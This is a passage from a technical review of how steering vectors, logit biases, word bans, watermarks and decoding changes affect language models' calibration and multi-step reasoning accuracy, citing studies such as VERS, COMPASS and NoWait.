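Part of the improvement may come from lowering confidence on every answer, which helps any overconfident model. On PopQA, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced Llama's ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. This could happen if the model gave nearly the same confidence for every answer, as in the second version of the ten-question example. A control experiment also suggests that the vector does not represent correctness. Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen's wrong answers with other plausible wrong answers, or with unrelated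 phrases such as "board game" for a person's occupation. These replacements reduced the model's preference for high confidence ratings about as much as inserting the correct answer did. They conclude that the model is confident in the answer it gave, whether or not that answer is true.

Zhao and colleagues also compared steering with methods that correct the stated number afterwards. Platt scaling, which passes the number through a fitted S-shaped curve, had a lower ECE than the best steering strength in all four settings they tested. Its ECE was 0.008 on PopQA with Llama, compared with 0.020 for steering, and 0.016 on NQOpen with Qwen, compared with 0.103. Temperature scaling did worse than steering in three of the four settings. The comparison isn't exact, because the corrections were fitted on half of the questions and tested on the other half, while the steering results cover all the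 questions. Platt scaling changes only the reported number, not the logits the model uses to generate text. The comparison reports only ECE, so it doesn't show which method better separates right answers from wrong ones.

Miao and Ungar choose a different steering strength for each question. They use a linear probe on the model's hidden state at the end of the question to estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly. They then look up the strength that, on average, makes the model state that level of confidence. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence on maths problems.

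| Model | Without steering | With adaptive steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar describe the improvement as a factor of 4 to 7, but it ranges from 3.4 to 10.6 in their own figures. SteerConf, which uses cautious and confident prompts, did much worse than adaptive steering, with errors between 0.195 and 0.463.

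The probe's estimate is already a confidence score, so a developer could show it to the user directly instead of steering the model to say it. Miao and Ungar's comparison doesn't include this option. Steering may therefore add little to the calibration beyond putting the probe's estimate into the model's own words.

The model also solved the problems in a separate, unsteered run. When Miao and Ungar steered confidence while the model was both solving the problem and rating its confidence, accuracy fell further the more they changed the stated confidence. In Qwen, the confidence and accuracy directions had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it did both tasks at once. Steering the model along one direction could then easily disturb the other.

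### Calibration as a side effect

These confidence vectors were designed to improve calibration, so a vector designed for politeness or brevity could affect it quite differently.

Nikas and colleagues ran the closest test. Their main vectors represent ambiguity as the average difference between ambiguous sentences and clearer versions of them, such as "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are married to each other". Adding such a vector should lower a model's confidence on questions that have several readings. Across seven models, the benefits were sporadic. On open-ended questions, steering reduced Llama 3.3 70B's calibration error, measured with a version of ECE without bins, from 0.543 to 0.458, but it also reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers (F1) from 0.554 to 0.504. The chosen steering strength was very high, at twice the typical length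 of the hidden state.

Correcting the models' outputs could also provide most of this benefit. Nikas and colleagues applied temperature scaling, Platt scaling and two similar corrections to the steered and unsteered models. After these corrections, steering made confidence scores based on token probabilities more useful for decisions in only one of the seven models, Llama 3.3 70B.

As a control, Nikas and colleagues steered the same model with a sentiment vector, which is unrelated to confidence, and with 20 random vectors. The sentiment vector hardly changed calibration. The random vectors also had little effect, and it was mainly on stated confidence. This suggests that editing hidden states does not in itself damage calibration. But they used the sentiment vector at the strength that gave the best confidence scores, whereas a developer would choose the strength that changes the sentiment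 enough, so their results would not show a harmful effect at that strength.

No study seems to have compared how a logit bias and a steering vector affect the calibration of answer probabilities when both change the same behaviour by the same amount. A developer can use the odds formula to calculate the damage from a constant bias on an answer token, but has to measure the damage from a steering vector at a middle layer.

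## Chain-of-thought and multi-step reasoning

An intervention has only one opportunity to cause an error in a multiple-choice question scored on a single letter, but hundreds or thousands in a chain of thought, because each token the model writes becomes input to the rest of the answer. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance, independent of the others, of introducing an error that the model never repairs. The probability that an answer of n tokens has no such error is then 0.999^n, which is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and less than 1% for 5,000.

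Real models do much better than this. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that reasons at length in writing before it answers, on 400 competition-style maths problems from the MATH dataset. Its responses averaged 5,520 tokens, and 91.4% of the final answers were correct. Under the same assumption of independence, this accuracy implies one unrepaired error in about 61,000 tokens. An intervention that doubled this rate would lower accuracy to 83.5%, but no test of single tokens could detect the change.

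The assumption also implies that halving the length of these answers would raise accuracy to 95.6%. In practice, shortening a model's reasoning often lowers accuracy, probably because it removes some steps where the model would have caught a mistake. An intervention can therefore lower accuracy by adding errors or by removing the steps that would correct them.

*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) lists accuracy and the number of generated tokens as the two main measures for methods that shorten reasoning. Neither measure shows whether the steps are valid or whether the answer follows from them.

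### Raj's test of CAA on maths problems

Raj found that CAA made models worse at maths, a loss that had largely not shown up in multiple-choice tests. Raj used CAA to steer four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. Each model was steered both up and down on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, for 56 conditions in total.

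For each behaviour, Raj picked the layer where steering had the most effect and tried strengths from −2 to 2. A strength was acceptable only if any loss of accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag stayed within a set limit. Under the 3-point limit, for example, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy had to be at least −3 points on all three tests. Raj took the acceptable strength with the largest effect on the behaviour and tested it on new questions without further tuning.

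With a 1-point limit, 32 of the 56 conditions allowed no steering at all, and only 9 of the other 24 stayed within the limit on the new questions. With a 3-point limit, 55 conditions allowed some steering; 44 of these stayed within the limit on the new questions, and 40 also kept their effect on the behaviour.

Raj then tested the 3-point settings on 64 questions from GSM8K. The models wrote out their solutions but were scored only on the final number. Accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average, but the confidence interval excluded zero in only 14 of the 56 conditions.

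Sixty-four questions are too few to detect a moderate loss, so the other 42 conditions aren't evidence that steering was harmless. If steering made ten correct answers wrong and four wrong answers correct, accuracy would fall by 9.4 points, but the 95% interval would extend about 11 points either side and so include zero. The average over all conditions is more reliable than the result for any single condition, though all the conditions use the same 64 questions.

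Errors compounding across steps could explain why maths suffered more. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and steering lowers the chance of getting each one right from 98% to 96%. A one-step test would show a loss of 2 points, which is within Raj's limit. But the chance of getting all five steps right would fall from 90% to 82%.

The vectors may also have damaged arithmetic more than general knowledge, since none of the three protected tests focuses on arithmetic, although MMLU includes some maths questions. Eleven of the 55 settings had also failed the multiple-choice check on new questions, so that check did catch some of the harmful ones. Larger losses on GSM8K tended to go with stronger steering, with a rank correlation of 0.57. Asking the same MMLU questions with and without written reasoning could separate compounding from a weakness in arithmetic.

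A developer who steers with CAA therefore can't rely on a multiple-choice test to show that reasoning is intact. The test would be even weaker for a logit bias, because scoring only the answer letters can't detect a bias on other tokens.

### Steering towards shorter reasoning

Steering can also change how a model reasons with little effect on its final answers. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, built a vector that makes reasoning models write less. For 50 problems, they paired the model's own long solution with a terse one from GPT-4o, ran both through the model and averaged the differences between their hidden states at the last token. They then added this vector at one layer for every generated token.

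They set the strength γ with a limit on the KL divergence. With Q for the original next-token distribution and P for the steered one, they prove that

KL(Q‖P) ≤ ¼a²γ² + ¼aLγ³ + (1/16)L²γ⁴

Here a is the rate at which the logits change along the steering vector, and L limits how quickly that rate can change. If L is close to zero, keeping the divergence below ε requires γ ≤ 2√ε/a. The paper uses ε = 0.001.

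The table shows final-answer accuracy and average length on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 MATH problems.

| Model and test | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering | Tokens without steering | Tokens with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 88.8% | 89.0% | 3,984 | 1,543 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 88.6% | 88.6% | 1,080 | 536 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 89.2% | 89.2% | 3,554 | 2,353 |
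| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 89.1% | 89.3% | 2,610 | 850 |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 4,508 | 2,222 |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 96.5% | 96.4% | 1,530 | 830 |

Steering removed between 34% and 67% of the text and hardly changed accuracy. Azizi and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and 500 questions are too few to rule out a loss of a point or two. When they raised the steering strength further on the 7B model, its reasoning kept getting shorter but accuracy fell sharply. A prompt asking for very short drafts of each step came close to steering on this model, with 88.2% accuracy and 1,852 tokens on MATH-500.

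The KL limit alone doesn't guarantee these results. A divergence of 0.001 per token can add up to about 4 over an answer of 3,984 tokens, which is far too much for Pinsker's inequality to rule out a large loss. The proof also covers changing only one hidden state at a time, whereas the method steers every generated token, and earlier changes can affect later tokens through the cache. The limit is still useful for choosing a steering strength, since the strength it gave was close to the point where accuracy began to fall.

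### Steering that starts a chain of thought

Steering can also make a model reason when its prompt asks for an immediate answer. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) had models answer maths questions directly and recorded every attention head's output at the last token of the prompt. For each head, they computed the direction θ from its average output before wrong answers to its average output before right ones. Steering moves the head's output along θ, as in ITI.

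Instead of choosing heads by probe accuracy, as ITI does, COMPASS estimates how much steering each head would raise the logits of first tokens that are typical of correct answers:

s = Δp · (WQσθ)

Here Δp is the difference in each first token's frequency between correct and incorrect answers. As before, W is the unembedding matrix, Q is the matrix that maps a head's output into the residual stream, and σ is the standard deviation along θ. COMPASS steers the eight heads with the highest scores.

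In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find features that are more active when a prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. They then raised a single feature only while the model was generating its first token. The table gives final-answer accuracy on GSM8K for some of the models in both studies.

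| Study and model | Direct answer | Direct prompt with steering | Chain-of-thought prompt | Average tokens with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.8% | 83.7% | 83.4% | 143 |
| Dutta and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | 76.2% | 89.8% | 92.3% | 138 |
| Dutta and colleagues, Gemma 4 12B | 49.4% | 88.0% | 96.1% | 140 |
| He and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% | 83 |
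| He and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% | 53 |
| He and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 141 |
| He and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% | 101 |

Steering raised accuracy by 14 to 53 points over direct answers, but a chain-of-thought prompt was more accurate in all but one comparison. The steered answers were often much shorter. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, used 53 tokens with steering and 268 with the prompt. Dutta and colleagues report an average gain of 16 points on GSM8K, but the gains for the three models in their results average 23.

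Qwen3 4B's low score with a chain-of-thought prompt, 61.1%, probably reflects a length limit. The same model scored 92.3% in the other study. In the study by He and colleagues, its answers on a science test averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, which suggests that a limit of about 512 tokens cut most of them off.

The baseline prompts told the models not to explain their answers, and steering mostly undid that instruction, so these gains don't show that steering made the models better at reasoning. For example, Llama 3.1 8B answered a question about milking 30 sheep with "15 kg". With COMPASS, it began "To find the total", calculated the amount for each half of the flock and reached the correct answer of 45.

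COMPASS also calls its method steering, but the method is closer to an output-layer intervention than that term suggests. In Llama 3.1 8B, the selected heads were all in layer 32, the last layer, so the altered state passes through only that layer's MLP, the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, with no further attention blocks. Correct answers typically began with the token "To", which Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector also favoured. A logit bias on "To" at the first step might therefore produce much of the gain, but Dutta and colleagues did not test this.

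Steering a model to reason correctly is harder than steering it to start reasoning. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters to solve a number puzzle by writing out its search and marking each time it backtracks. Near the end of a solution, probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering along the probes' directions did not reliably improve the answers, and neither did steering with vectors optimised for that purpose. This model always writes out its reasoning, so a vector can't help just by getting it to start. The result may not hold for much larger models.

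Some steering does seem to improve longer reasoning. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that redirecting reasoning models from a wrong path raised their accuracy by 7 points. The method first selects features that raise the logits of words typical of a reasoning strategy, so this is another case where successful steering is linked to its effect on a few words.

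### When steering damages reasoning

The effect of steering depends heavily on the direction and the choice of heads. Dutta and colleagues also tested ITI with directions for correct answers, which lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42.4% to 23.6%. On GSM8K, reversing the COMPASS direction lowered the same model's accuracy from 65.0% to 46.8%. A random vector of the same size lowered accuracy on MATH-500 only slightly, from 40.8% without steering to 39.7%. The reversed vector may have lowered accuracy by discouraging written reasoning, which would be a change of strategy rather than a breakdown.

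He et al. found a loss that is harder to explain in this way. They asked Qwen3 4B to reason step by step and suppressed 25 reasoning-related features throughout. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the answers grew slightly longer, from 421 to 479 tokens. If there was a limit of about 512 tokens, it would have cut off more of these longer answers, so part of the loss may be an artefact.

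He et al.'s result on a logic task from BIG-Bench Hard doesn't have this problem. Accuracy fell from 98.8% to 62.8%, but the model still wrote 401 tokens on average, down from 458. They measured only final answers and length, so it is unclear whether the individual steps were wrong or the conclusion no longer followed from them.

### Banning words such as "wait"

Output-layer methods can shorten reasoning by making it harder for the model to start checking its work. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) presents a simple version, NoWait, which sets the logits of words such as "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "maybe" to a large negative value at every decoding step.

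NoWait's list of banned words includes "other", "now" and "any", which are common in mathematical writing. The method looks for tokens that contain a listed word, so "any" also matches "many" and "now" matches "know". The researchers removed unsuitable matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh". The side effects of such a ban depend on how careful this filtering is.

*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a more selective ban on "wait", which applies only when the model gives the word a low probability. It uses this condition because checks that confirm an earlier result tend to begin with a less probable token than other checks do. The software already has this probability, so the method needs no extra pass through the network. The paper reports shorter answers with no loss of performance.

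*Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression* (2025) reports that a gate based on the model's certainty shortened R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers by 28.7% on AIME 2024 without lowering accuracy. AIME 2024 has only 30 competition problems, so a small loss of accuracy could easily go undetected.

### Word bans and steering on the same questions

Vitenko tested both families with the same model and questions. The steering method, VERS, uses a pair of models that translate a hidden state into a written description and back. Vitenko chose 35 points in one solution where Qwen3-1.7B was about to generate text doubting its earlier work, and edited the description at each point so that it predicted a normal next step. The steering vector is the average difference between the hidden states translated back from the original and edited descriptions.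 VERS adds this vector at layer 20 of 28, but only at paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens. At full strength, the added vector has the same magnitude as the hidden state.

The output-layer method banned eight words, including "Wait", "But" and "However". One version applied the ban at every token, and the other only at the start of a paragraph, where VERS also acts. Vitenko also tested SEAL, a steering method that favours carrying out steps over reflecting on them. The table shows changes in final-answer accuracy on the 400 MATH questions, with four answers per question.

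| Method on Qwen3-1.7B | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERS, full strength | 32.2% | −3.12 | −4.62 to −1.69 |
| VERS, half strength | 29.8% | −1.62 | −3.00 to −0.31 |
| SEAL, tuned | 18.6% | −1.75 | −3.38 to −0.25 |
| Word ban at paragraph starts | 24.8% | −2.62 | −4.00 to −1.31 |
| Word ban everywhere | 30.5% | −5.06 | −7.00 to −3.25 |

VERS steering at half strength and the ban applied everywhere saved almost the same share of tokens, so comparing them is close to a comparison at equal effect. The ban reduced accuracy about three times as much. Half-strength VERS saved more tokens than the ban applied only at paragraph starts. Its accuracy was also 1.0 point higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

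The results were different on 128 harder competition problems. Without intervention, Qwen3-1.7B solved 50.0% of them and the larger Qwen3-8B solved 72.7%.

| Method | 1.7B: tokens saved | 1.7B: change in accuracy | 8B: tokens saved | 8B: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERS, main strength | 14.1% | −7.0 | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| Word ban at paragraph starts | 12.6% | −6.5 | 13.1% | −2.6 |
| SEAL, default strength | 3.7% | −4.3 | 6.3% | −2.1 |

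On the larger model, the ban saved more tokens than VERS and lost slightly less accuracy. The differences are small, but they give no reason to prefer steering on hard problems. The comparison also leaves out milder output-layer methods. Vitenko tuned the strength of VERS on separate questions, but a complete ban can't be tuned. A moderate penalty on the same words might have done better.

Both methods probably do harm by removing useful checks. With VERS, the accuracy loss on MATH-500 grew from zero on the easiest of five levels to 8.2 points on the hardest. Vitenko trained a probe to predict when a check was about to correct a mistake, and used it to switch steering off at those points. This gate preserved no more accuracy than switching steering off at the same share of paragraph breaks chosen at random. Using information from the hidden states therefore does not guarantee a useful gate.

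### Damage from the size of the change

Vitenko's control experiment on MATH-500 tested steering with three random vectors that had the same length and timing as VERS, and they raised accuracy by 0 to 0.35 points. Contrary to the claim that steering corrupts reasoning, adding a vector as long as the hidden state at dozens of points in a solution did no measurable harm to final answers. The vectors were added at only about 3% to 5% of tokens, however, and might do more harm if added at every token.

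Vitenko also measured how much steering acts through the KV cache by running 789 finished answers through the model twice, once with steering and once without. Steering greatly changed the probability of the token right after each paragraph break. For all other tokens, the median ratio between the two probabilities was 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2.

In this case, steering influenced later reasoning mostly through the words it led the model to write, as an output-layer intervention does. The cache also had some effect. In a 4,000-token answer, the remaining 0.9% would be about 36 tokens, and changing one critical token can alter the answer.

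### Ending the thinking early

Reasoning models mark the end of their thinking with a special token and then write the answer. Raising that token's logit makes them stop sooner. Suppose the token has a probability of 1% at each paragraph break, so that thinking lasts 100 paragraphs on average. Adding 2 to the logit raises the probability to about 7% and shortens the average to about 14 paragraphs. The increase applies whether or not the model has finished its work, so it can cut off a necessary step.

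Vitenko tested the extreme case of forcing the model to stop. On 387 mostly difficult questions, Qwen3-1.7B thought until it gave the same trial answer four times in a row. It then continued from the same text in several ways.

| What happened next | Final-answer accuracy | Further thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The software returned the trial answer | 39.5% | 0 |
| The model had to stop thinking and write an answer | 49.4% | 0 |
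| The model kept thinking | 53.2% | 2,388 |
| The model kept thinking under VERS | 53.0% | 588 |

Forcing the end of thinking lowered the score by 3.9 points, even though the answer seemed settled. Steering removed 75% of the remaining thinking and lowered the measured score by only 0.3 points, with an interval from a loss of 3.2 to a gain of 2.7. In this case, forcing the end of thinking at the output layer left the network intact but stopped it from doing useful reasoning.

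A gate can reduce this problem. DEER, another method in Vitenko's comparison, prompts the model for a trial answer each time it writes "Wait" and ends the thinking if the model's confidence is above 0.95. On the 400 MATH questions, DEER saved 37.6% of tokens and lost 2.94 points, which is a larger saving than full-strength VERS for about the same loss. On the competition problems with the 1.7B model, DEER lost 2.2 points and VERS lost 7.0, but DEER saved only 7.6% of tokens.

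### Required formats

A format constraint bans every token that would break a required format, such as a single number or a valid data record. If the format leaves no room for reasoning, the model has to answer immediately. In experiments by He and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.5% on GSM8K when it answered directly and 79.3% when it reasoned first. These experiments used prompts rather than a ban on tokens, so the gap is only a rough indication of how much accuracy a format constraint could lose.

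A defender of format constraints can reply that this is the fault of the particular format rather than of the constraint. If the reasoning field comes before the answer field, the model can work through the problem and still produce output that software can read. If the answer field comes first, the reasoning can only justify an answer already given. A fair test of the constraint itself should therefore compare constrained and unconstrained answers with the same fields in the same order.

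### Watermarks

A watermark makes generated text detectable by favouring certain tokens. In a common design, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two parts, differently at each step, and adds a bias δ to the logits of one part. If the parts are equal in size and the division is random, the correct number in a sum and the most likely wrong number fall into different parts half the time. The bias therefore favours the wrong number in a quarter of cases and the correct one in another quarter.

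The bias can lower the correct number's probability more than it can raise it. With δ = 2, a probability of 99% falls to 93% when the bias favours the rival number, but rises only to 99.9% when it favours the correct one. The average across all cases is 97.7%. Over 20 such sums, the chance of getting them all right falls from 82% to 63%.

The loss is much smaller if the model is more confident. At an original probability of 99.99%, the chance of getting all 20 right falls only from 99.8% to 99.5%. In both examples, there is no loss if the software always picks the most likely token, because a bias of 2 is too small to change which number ranks first. The effect of a watermark on reasoning therefore depends on δ, the model's confidence, and how the software chooses tokens.

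### Contrastive decoding in a calculation

Contrastive decoding can cause errors even when the software always picks the top-scoring token, as in the "Paris" and "Lyon" example. In the baker problem, the main model gives "19" a probability of 0.73 and "20" a probability of 0.27. If a weaker model gives them 0.80 and 0.05, their scores are −0.09 and 1.69, so the software picks "20", which is the wrong sum.

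A common safeguard excludes tokens whose probability under the main model is less than a tenth of the top token's. It doesn't help here, because 0.27 is more than a third of 0.73. If the main model instead gave "19" a probability of 0.95, every other token would have at most 0.05, and the safeguard would exclude them all. Contrastive decoding is therefore most likely to cause errors in steps where the main model gives no token a very high probability. These can also be the steps where a second model's information is most useful, so the method may help on some problems and hurt on others.

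### The quality of the reasoning text

A model can reach a correct answer through unsound reasoning. Jia and Mu's models often reached the right answer without using an altered step, so a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

Vitenko checked the text itself by giving a language model 200 pairs of solutions to MATH-500 problems. Each pair had one solution written with VERS and one without, and neither was labeled. The model judged whether each solution would be acceptable as a worked example for a student. It accepted 85.0% of the solutions written without VERS and 83.5% of those written with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the hardest problems, it accepted 75.0% and 67.5%, but there were only 40 pairs.

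Both solutions in every pair had the correct final answer, so the test did not assess the text of solutions that steering made wrong. Vitenko did not run the same test on the word ban, so it is unclear which method produces better explanations.

Some side effects were visible without a judge. In one example, the word ban stopped Qwen3-1.7B from expressing doubt in English, but the model continued checking its work in Chinese. VERS at full strength made the same model switch into Chinese in 37% of its answers to the competition problems. The largest model Vitenko steered, with 235 billion parameters, reached the length limit in 39% of its answers when the steering was too strong. Raj also found that some steered answers from Llama 3.1 8B to open-ended prompts had not ended after 4,096 tokens.
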